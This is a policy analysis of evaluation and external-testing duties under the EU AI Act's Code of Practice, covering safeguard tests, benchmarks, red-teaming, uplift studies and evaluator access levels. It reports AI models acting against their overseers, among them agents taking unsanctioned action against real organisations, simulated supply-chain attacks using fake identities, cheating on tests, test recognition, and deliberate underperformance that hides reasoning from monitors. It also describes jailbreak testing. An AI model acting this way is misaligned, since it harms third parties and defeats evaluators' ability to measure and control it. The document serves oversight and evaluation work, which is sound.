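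Testers also have to decide how to score a model's refusal to do a dangerous task. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which treats the model as able but unwilling to help. This may overstate the model's ability, but counting refusals as failures could hide a dangerous ability.

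Appendix 3.3 requires companies to test their safeguards, including under attack. A company might accept that its model could explain how to make a dangerous pathogen but argue that a filter blocks such questions. It would then have to try to get past the filter, for instance with prompts designed to defeat it (jailbreaks). If outsiders can retrain the model, the company would also have to check whether retraining removes the model's refusals. Companies must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more they rely on it.

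Companies have few agreed methods to follow here. A June 2026 report from GovAI, a research organisation, found none for evaluating safeguards against biological misuse. Two companies could therefore both report that their filters withstood attack, even if one had tried much harder than the other to break its own.

Appendix 3 also sets conditions for the testers' qualifications, time and access, and for the involvement of outside evaluators.

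### What goes into the Model Report

The Model Report brings the assessment together and explains why the company decided to release the model.

| Part | Required contents |
|---|---|
| The model | Its design, training, abilities, versions and expected uses; how the company intends it to behave, including its system prompt (standing instructions) |
| The decision | Why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins, who or what influenced the decision, and what would make the justification fail |
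| The risks | How the company identified them, its scenarios and estimates, and a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited |
| The evaluations | All relevant results, with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines |
| Samples | At least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks |
| Protection | Safety and security measures, and the limits of the safety measures |
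| Outside checks | Available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason why no external evaluator took part in testing |
| Coming changes | Development plans for the next six months and any developments that materially change systemic risks |

The samples let the AI Office check what produced a score. They might show, for example, that the model failed a task only because the test software crashed. However, five samples will miss many problems. If a fault affects 10% of runs, five random samples have only about a 41% chance of including an affected run (1 − 0.9^5). The AI Office's right to ask for more samples is therefore important, as is the company's separate duty to include any individual runs that strongly influenced its view of a risk.

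A company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The AI Office can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the company first supplies an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months, or sooner if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

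Signatories need to publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive information from these summaries.

### The rule for similarly safe or safer models

A company does not have to do everything again for a model that poses no more risk than one it has already assessed. Suppose it releases a large model in spring and a smaller, cheaper version in autumn. To treat the smaller one as a "similarly safe or safer model", it goes through these steps for each risk:

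1. It chooses a safe reference model. The large model qualifies if it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report. The company must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the company developed it, and must have no other reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.
2. It identifies the smaller model's risks and checks that it does not foresee any materially different way for them to cause harm.
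3. It runs light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The smaller model must not score higher, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
4. It checks for other known differences that could materially increase the risk, such as weaker safeguards.
5. It allows a wide enough margin for uncertainty and justifies its conclusion in the Model Report.

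If the smaller model passes for cyber offence but not for manipulation, the company can skip external evaluation only for cyber offence. It also does not have to give outside evaluators free access after launch to study that risk. If the model passes for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. A qualifying model still needs a Model Report and an internal risk assessment, but the company does not have to publish a summary of the report and can reuse earlier work that remains valid.

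The rule saves effort on minor releases, but its first step lets a company use a reference model that never went through the Code's assessment, if that model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The company only has to know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The third step also relies on lightweight benchmarks, which may miss a new ability they were not designed to measure.

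If the reference model later loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that it is dangerous, the company has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

### A requirement that moves with the field

The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It applies this higher level to model evaluation, elicitation, risk modelling, risk estimation and tests of safeguards. A Signatory therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one.

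Taken literally, the definition means that if every provider adopts the most advanced method, that method becomes best practice and is no longer state of the art, even if nobody has invented a better one. The AI Office would be unlikely to insist on this, because the Code is supposed to be read in light of its purpose. One of its recitals also allows a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

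A standard could, for example, pass a model that solves fewer than 10 of 50 set hacking tasks. The company would then know before launch whether its model had passed. Under the Code, the company has to judge for itself whether its method is advanced enough, and it may learn only after launch that the AI Office disagrees.

But the fixed test would soon become outdated, because its tasks could leak into training data or attackers could find ways of using models that it did not cover. Under the Code, the requirement changes without an amendment to the text. A major advance in evaluation methods is also one of the listed grounds for updating a Model Report, so it can affect models already on the market.

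The AI Office could enforce the fixed test simply by running the 50 tasks, but it would have difficulty acting against a dangerous model that passed. Under the Code, the AI Office can challenge a poor method even if the whole industry uses it, but it needs enough expertise to show that a better one was available. Signatories must keep their reasons for choosing a method and provide them on request, which at least gives the AI Office something specific to challenge.

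The Code's firmest requirements concern deadlines, documents and samples. The AI Office can easily tell whether a Model Report is late or contains only four samples from an evaluation. Proving that a company set its risk tiers too high is much harder, although that decision matters more for safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations and their supporters complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

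The freedom to choose methods also makes results hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) found that providers assess and report biological risk using different methods, baselines and formats. One company might measure how much more its model helps beginners than an internet search does, while another compares its model's answers with those of experts. Both results could be sound, but the AI Office could not easily tell which model was more dangerous. GovAI recommends a standardised format for reporting how much help a model gives, and specified responses for each capability threshold.

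Martino Lena also sees too much discretion but thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong goal. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where companies make value judgements, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Providers would have to explain their decision at each point. She goes too far in suggesting that providers do not have to disclose such judgements as decisions. Signatories must already record key decisions and explain their scoring in the Model Report. A common list would still make the explanations easier to compare, and she is right that better science alone cannot settle how much harm is acceptable.

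A common reporting format seems the easier improvement. The AI Office could let companies choose their own tests but require them all to report the same details in the same way, including the number of attempts, the tools available and the treatment of refusals.

### The Taskforce and new guidance

Some questions about the Code go to the Signatory Taskforce, which the Signatories set up to help apply the Code consistently. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce.

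CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that on 17 July 2026 the AI Office explained how data on the use of a released model can help a company monitor the model's risks. The AI Office also reviewed the copyright measure that requires Signatories to tell rights holders about the programs (web crawlers) that collect their training material, and whether these programs respect instructions not to copy a site.

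The most important topic was "marginal-risk" clauses. Some safety frameworks let a company consider going further with its own models if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe one, on the argument that one more dangerous model may add little to an existing risk. The AI Office said that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, but CADE's account gives no test for what counts as exceptional. Allowing these clauses is hard to reconcile with the Code's rule that a Signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. If several companies relied on each other's releases in this way, the level of accepted risk could keep rising.

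The Commission has also begun to publish more detailed interpretation. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk and includes a checklist. A similar document on Appendix 3 could give examples of adequate elicitation or of attacks that a safeguard should withstand. GovAI's report does some of this for biological risk, but several of its recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

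Guidance on the Code also matters to companies that have not signed it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests show that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

When the Code came out, the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter asked for regular revisions, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance in between. On a two-year schedule, the first revision would be due in mid-2027.

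## Which evaluation tools exist, and do they measure what the law asks about?

A provider can download hundreds of tests for language models, along with free software to run them. Researchers wrote the most widely used tests to measure knowledge and reasoning, so they reveal little about systemic risk. Tests closer to what the law covers, such as simulated cyberattacks, are harder to build and interpret, and there is less agreed guidance on how to run them.

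No single test can measure a systemic risk. Suppose a criminal gang wants to use a model to shut down several hospitals. The model has to be able to find a way into the hospitals' networks, the gang has to get past the model's safeguards, and the model's help has to add something to what the gang could do alone. Each condition requires a different kind of evaluation, and the provider then has to combine the results into an estimate of the risk.

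### Question sets

Evaluators using a benchmark give every model the same written questions and score the answers. A simple program can score multiple-choice answers. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use a second language model as a judge and give it a detailed scoring guide. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of public evaluation institutes, recommends checking the judge's scores against human scores on a representative sample.

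Question sets cost little to run and are easy to repeat. If a model answers very few questions about software flaws correctly, it probably can't do much to help a criminal gang exploit them. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may be able to describe a flaw without being able to exploit it on a real network.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Their questions can leak into training data, and once all the leading models score near the top, the scores no longer distinguish them. Keeping the questions private reduces leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to check their quality.

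### Six benchmarks against the Code's lists

In *Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the Code of Practice's lists of model capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies) that can contribute to systemic risk. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies used, then chose five that seemed relevant to the Code, leaving out coding and mathematics tests. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer, expert-written benchmark would do better.

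The researchers then had to label each question with the capabilities and propensities it tests, from a list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and three language models labelled the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, so the researchers used it to label the full collection. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

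κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

The most common label was "tendency to hallucinate", which means presenting false information as fact. On average, it applied to 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions, while "lack of performance reliability" applied to 31.2%. These averages weight all six benchmarks equally, so they are not shares of the whole collection. A question could have several labels.

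| Capability or propensity | Questions, out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
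| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

Even the large numbers overstate the coverage. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The judge counted them because a wrong answer is a false statement, but a wrong answer to a chemistry question may only show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The collection also appears to contain 9,502 questions on handling images, sound and other media, but most of these only describe something visual in words.

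The researchers also grouped the labels under the four risks that Signatories must always assess. They reported coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is much too high because it includes all the questions on hallucination and bias, and counts questions with both labels twice. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

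Gemini, the model used as the judge, found about 76% of the capability labels the experts assigned, so the small counts may be too low. The experts' sample was also too small to check the rare categories. On average, a sample of that size would include only about 0.1 questions from the 31 on offensive cyber capabilities, so the good overall agreement is almost no evidence of how well Gemini recognises such questions. The zeros are still believable, since an exam question is a poor test of whether a model would evade its overseers.

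The total of 194,955 is probably inflated too. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, and most of the 115,700 counted here seem to be practice questions that come in the same download. Removing them would reduce the larger counts but leave the zeros unchanged.

The choice of benchmarks matters more because, as Prandi and colleagues acknowledge, companies also use specialised tests, many of them confidential. The study is good evidence that a provider could not show compliance using only these six benchmarks, but it doesn't establish that nobody was testing for cyber offence or loss of control. Evaluators have since published much more demanding cyber tests.

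### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. This is much closer to the hospital scenario than an exam is, because the model has to plan, try things and recover from mistakes.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes such tests on real software and hardware. The company compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rates rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite".

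Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. There may be too few challenges at each level for a precise comparison, or tasks that seem hard to people may not be hard for models. Either way, a provider should be careful about basing its risk tiers on difficulty labels. It could conclude from poor results on medium tasks that a model had not reached a tier, even though the model could already do some of the hard ones.

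Agent tests can also be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Evaluators can reduce this danger by cutting off internet access, but this makes the test less like a real attack.

### Studies of how much a model helps a person

An uplift study compares people who have a model's help with people who use only what they would have without it, such as an internet search. It addresses the risk of misuse more directly than a test of the model alone, because how much a model helps depends partly on the user's expertise. A beginner could gain more from a weaker model than a biologist gains from one that answers questions about pathogens well.

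These studies need many participants to give clear answers. Suppose 80 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Half may use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Ten of the 40 with the model succeed, and four of the 40 without it. The 95% range for the difference is roughly

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / 40 + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / 40)

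With p₁ = 0.25 and p₂ = 0.10, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a range from about −1 to +31. The results are consistent with the model making no difference, but also with it quadrupling a beginner's chances. A provider that wrote "no statistically significant uplift" in its Model Report would be correct, but this would not give the AI Office evidence that the model is safe.

The choice of participants and task also matters. Tests on beginners who give up after an afternoon show little about what a determined group could do in several months, and for ethical reasons nobody can run the study with a real weapon.

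### Tests of what a model tends to do

Most capability tests give a model a task, while a propensity test puts the model in a situation where it could misbehave and records how often it does. Propensity testing matters most for loss of control, where the harm does not depend on a malicious user.

Constantin (2026) describes one such test in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects, which other software might then have used. No real systems were involved. According to AISI, GPT-6 Astra took these unsanctioned actions more often than earlier OpenAI models.

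OpenAI's own testing was more favourable. It found GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, including at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be true, since a model can behave better in most situations and worse in one. But if a provider reported only one of these tests, the AI Office would get a very different picture of the model depending on which one.

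The 29.2% figure also depends on the situations AISI chose, so it does not mean that the model would attack other people's software in 29.2% of ordinary coding jobs. To estimate that rate, evaluators would also need to know how often similar situations arise in real use.

### Red-teaming and tests of safeguards

In red-teaming, people or programs search for ways to make a model misbehave and change their approach when an attempt fails. They can find weaknesses that nobody thought to cover in a fixed test. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if the attackers find nothing, they may only have lacked skill or time.

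Providers can reuse red-team findings. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which shows whether known vulnerabilities are still fixed. It also ran new automated attacks, which are needed to find new vulnerabilities.

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of requests still got through, and an attacker can try more than once.

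Even a perfect test result leaves room for repeated attacks. Suppose a provider makes 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and every attempt fails. If a share p of attempts would get through in the long run, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^300

With p = 1%, the chance is about 5%. At 95% confidence, the provider can therefore say only that the filter's true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. If the rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts gets through at least once with a probability of

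1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The test therefore supports a claim that the filter stops at least about 99% of attempts like those tested, but not that it will stop a persistent attacker. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.1%, the provider would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Even then, an attacker with 100 tries could have an almost 10% chance of success.

Real attacks may be worse than this calculation suggests. Three hundred rewordings of the same trick are much closer to one attempt than to 300. Attackers also learn from their failures, and one who finds a reliable jailbreak can reuse or share it.

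Other safeguards can make a successful attack less likely. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and has expanded its monitoring of them. If a provider notices an attacker after ten attempts and closes the account, the attacker may never reach 100. A provider that relies on monitoring therefore has to test how quickly it detects repeated attacks, as well as how often the model refuses. It should also report how varied its test attacks were and how much time and skill went into them.

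### Uneven coverage of the four risks

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed the available safety benchmarks. Vanschoren considered cyber tests quite mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. The study used the third draft of the Code and does not represent the Commission's position.

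| Risk | Example in Vanschoren's study | What the example leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Meta's CyberSecEval, a set of tests for offensive skills and weaknesses to attack | Whether a model could defeat a defended network |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | RAND's work on benchmarks of biological knowledge | Whether a person could turn that knowledge into a weapon |
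| Harmful manipulation | MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money | Whether a model could change the behaviour of many people |
| Loss of control | METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time | Whether a model would resist or evade human control |

The time horizon measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model with a longer horizon can work alone for longer, which could make losing control of it more serious, but a very capable model might still accept every instruction to stop.

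Vanschoren proposes testing in two stages. The first would cover all general-purpose models, using cheap tests of general capability and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. The second would use more expensive tests for specific risks, and would cover models that score above a threshold or that companies intend for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis. Expert groups would update the tests regularly, perhaps every six months.

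Staged testing would save smaller providers a lot of money, and it could give the Commission a better basis than training compute for deciding which models pose systemic risk. The weak point is the first stage, which relies on quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, the two risks for which Vanschoren finds the methods least developed. If those tests miss a risk, a model could skip the more thorough stage.

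### Shared software

Free software has made tests easier to repeat. AISI's Inspect is an open framework that sends tasks to a model, handles errors and records the results. It works with models from many providers and with models that evaluators run on their own machines. Its ready-made benchmarks include tests of cyber skills and safeguards. Singapore's Moonshot offers similar functions.

AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons, measures how well a model resists prompts meant to draw out dangerous or illegal content in 12 categories. Some prompts are secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass. Vanschoren notes that many models failed more than 10% of the time.

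Using the same software does not guarantee comparable results. Two teams could run the same hacking test in Inspect and get different scores because one gave the model ten minutes and the other ten hours. Inspect can record the time limit, but the evaluators have to choose it.

Cost also limits what evaluators can do. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This could free up money for the longer agent tasks.

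### The institutes' guidance

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) completed its first best-practice document. The network's ten members include the EU, the UK, the United States and Japan. The document is for third-party evaluators, but a provider could follow most of it too.

NAAIMES recommends that evaluators decide exactly what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. They should then inspect questions by hand and start with small trial runs. They should also keep full logs, including the model version, settings and judge's marks, so that others can check how a score came about.

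The most useful advice is about elicitation. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result.

Dividing the questions makes the final result less precise, because fewer questions are left to measure it. A benchmark of 200 questions might leave only 50. If the model answers 60% of those correctly, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 for all 200. NAAIMES calls the percentages for the split a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions would not need to use most of them for tuning.

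The document covers only automated tests, mainly of capabilities. It excludes red-teaming, agent tasks, propensity tests and uplift studies, although much of its advice also applies to agents. It doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. The shared guidance is therefore most detailed for question sets, which are usually the least informative kind of test for systemic risk.

A provider could reasonably cite the document as evidence of good practice under Article 55, which calls for "standardised protocols". However, following it creates no presumption of conformity, and it does not cover most of the tests in a full risk assessment. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

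The network's members are also working on how much evaluators should publish. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous details, such as working jailbreaks or data on biological weapons. This would let other experts judge the method without giving attackers instructions. The AI Office could still ask for more than is published.

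### How to read a perfect score

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows that even a very clear result needs a lot of interpretation. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one.

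Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results of the December 2026 report:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

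GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is enough to rule out luck on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But AISI ran every attempt on the same network, so more runs there would not show how the model performs on other networks.

The models also started from an easier position than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems, though no login credentials. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a network once they have a foothold, and weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

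The network had automated security controls but no security team. An attack that takes 15 hours gives defenders time to notice unusual activity and disconnect machines, so the test cannot show whether the models would have escaped detection or kept their access. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also less to exploit.

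Finally, AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it does not show what a member of the public could get it to do. To show that, a provider also needs evidence about refusals, filters and monitoring. The result applies more directly to someone who steals the model's parameters or finds a reliable jailbreak. OpenAI also offers approved security users a version with fewer refusals.

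Some conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access, and AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

Suppose a provider had set a risk tier at "breaking into a defended network without human help". GPT-6.2 Astra worked without human help, but it is unclear whether a network with automated controls and no live defenders counts as defended. Because the Code requires a safety margin, the provider should probably treat the tier as reached instead of waiting for a test with live defenders. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", its highest cyber risk level.

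The test also lost much of its value the first time it was used. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for longer. If future models also succeed every time, their results will differ only in speed and cost, so AISI will need a harder network to measure further progress.

### Models that recognise tests or underperform

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence than the Astra models' success, because a model may fail a task that it is able to do. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more computation or different prompts.

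A model's success on a test can also be misleading if the model cheated. NAAIMES warns that models may look up benchmark answers online, disable a check they would otherwise fail or find solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators can prevent or catch much of this by isolating the environment and reading the transcripts, which is one reason to keep complete logs.

Test recognition is harder to address. NAAIMES notes that a model's behaviour may change when something in the input suggests a test, such as an obviously invented company. This is especially a problem for propensity tests, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look safer than it is. Evaluators should report any case where the model writes that it seems to be in a test. But a model may react to such clues without mentioning them, and how to measure this is an open research problem.

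A model may also deliberately underperform, for instance if a high score would lead to restrictions. Better prompts may not fix this, because unclear instructions may not be the cause. Evaluators can look for odd patterns, such as a model that fixes difficult software faults but fails simple security tasks that need the same skills. They can also check whether the model's score jumps after a little retraining or when they reword the task. None of these checks can prove that a model is performing as well as it can.

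The AI Office should therefore ask for more evidence to support a low score than a high one. This matters especially for the Code's rule on similarly safe or safer models, where a low score counts in the company's favour.

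## When must outsiders test a model, and what access must they get?

The AI Act lets a provider do all its testing itself. The Code of Practice requires outside testers for models with systemic risk, before and after release. But it allows exceptions and requires only "adequate" access, which leaves companies a lot of room for interpretation.

### What the Act itself requires

Article 55, as reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not specify who must carry out the evaluation and adversarial testing. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers should test "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". *Annex XI* requires a description of "internal and/or external adversarial testing" where applicable. A provider that uses only its own staff can therefore comply with the Act if its tests are good enough.

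The AI Office would have difficulty showing that internal testing alone is not "appropriate" for an especially dangerous model, because a recital can help interpret the articles but cannot create a duty by itself.

The Code's drafters initially proposed a stronger requirement. The Decoder quotes a first draft in which Signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators. The final text does not list the AI Office as a tester.

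Only Signatories have made this commitment. But the Code is the benchmark for other providers too, so a non-signatory that uses no outside testers should be ready to explain why.

### The duty and its exceptions

Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a Signatory to have qualified independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to testing it itself. This duty applies separately to each risk, so a company might need a security firm to test for cyber offence and biologists to test whether the model can help with biological weapons.

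The company can skip outside evaluation if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question. It can also do so if it fails to find qualified evaluators, provided it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified.

If the company cannot find outside testers, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code gives no formula for this. Suppose a company has set a cyber risk tier at solving 50% of certain hacking tasks, but normally treats the tier as reached at 40% to leave a safety margin. Without outside testers, it is less likely to learn that its own team missed a better way of prompting the model, so it might lower the trigger to 30%. A model that scores 35% would then need the stronger safeguards for that tier, although it would not have needed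 them after a satisfactory outside evaluation. If the company leaves the trigger at 40%, it should have to show that the existing margin already covers the added uncertainty.

This exception is sensible in principle because few organisations can do these evaluations. Without it, a company might have to delay a release until a good evaluator was available, or hire a poor one to meet the requirement.

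However, the conditions cover the search, not the terms the company offers. A company could advertise for 20 business days, offer a low fee and one week of access, and then report that nobody suitable had applied. It also decides for itself whether applicants are qualified.

The AI Office could close most of this loophole through how it interprets the Code. The Code requires companies to give outside evaluators adequate access, time and resources, so a search that offers less should not qualify a company for the exception. Companies must explain in the Model Report how they met the conditions for the exception. The AI Office could also ask for the text of the call, the applications and the reasons for rejecting them.

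### What outside testers must receive

Appendix 3.4 sets out what any evaluation team needs, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to outsiders. Access to the model includes, as appropriate, its reasoning traces (the working that it writes out before it answers) and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can also include three kinds of technical data:

- **Logits:** the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token.
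- **Activations:** the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a text.
- **Gradients:** measures of how the model's output would change if its parameters or inputs changed slightly.

Evaluators also need information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. They need enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineering support to check whether a software fault or a refusal has lowered a score.

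The Code describes a period of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, but this is guidance rather than a fixed minimum. A team may need less time to repeat an established test and much more to build a new one.

The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. This helps keep the test questions out of the company's training data.

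Reasoning traces may become less useful to evaluators. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its traces. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could also underperform on evaluations without being detected. An evaluator who sees only answers and traces could therefore miss deliberate underperformance, which strengthens the case for giving evaluators access to the model's activations.

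### Three levels of access

The qualification "as appropriate" makes it hard to tell how much of this list an evaluator can insist on. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make the requirement more concrete, with each level including everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
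|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and reasoning traces, earlier training snapshots, a version without safety training, filters switched off | System prompt, dangerous topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, filter responses | Detailed internal test methods, tool and sampling settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
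| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters, and freedom to change the training objective | Contents of datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Major jumps in capability where the release decision depends on the results |

At AL1, an evaluator can find obvious weaknesses and check whether the filters are hiding a dangerous ability. The main limitation is that nobody can try every possible question. The security risk is fairly low because the evaluator sees little of how the model works, although a dishonest evaluator could use the version without safety training to plan a real attack.

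AL2 allows more precise measurements. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the chances the model assigns to each token, the evaluator can calculate the chance of an exact answer directly:

log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

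Here p₁ is the chance of the first token, p₂ the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The method works only for wordings the evaluator has thought of, and a model can phrase dangerous advice in many ways. Fine-tuning helps because a little retraining can bring out an ability the model normally does not show.

The security risk also rises at AL2. Someone who can see log-probabilities may be able to work out parts of the model's architecture, and a leaked method for getting past the filters would help attackers.

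At AL3, evaluators can look inside the model for signs of deception or deliberate underperformance. They might also be able to reconstruct some of its parameters, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators have not yet piloted this access on closed models. Its benefits for the leading closed models are therefore extrapolated from evidence on models whose parameters anyone can download.

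Tlaie and Farrell had already argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. Tlaie worked on both papers, so this support is not fully independent.

Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the model's parameters on their own servers and having evaluators work through a restricted interface or on site. Temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements also help. With these precautions, Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible today.

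They treat AL1 as current best practice and the minimum under the Code, and AL2 as the state of the art. For a new leading model, AL2 seems closer to what the Code requires, because outside evaluators must meet the same Appendix 3 standards as the company's own team. Those standards include state-of-the-art elicitation. The Code lists fine-tuning as one way to achieve this, but AL1 does not include it.

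The levels are less helpful for deciding how much time evaluators need. The paper says AL1 evaluators have too little time to design their own tests, but its table lists the same 20-day minimum for AL1 and AL2.

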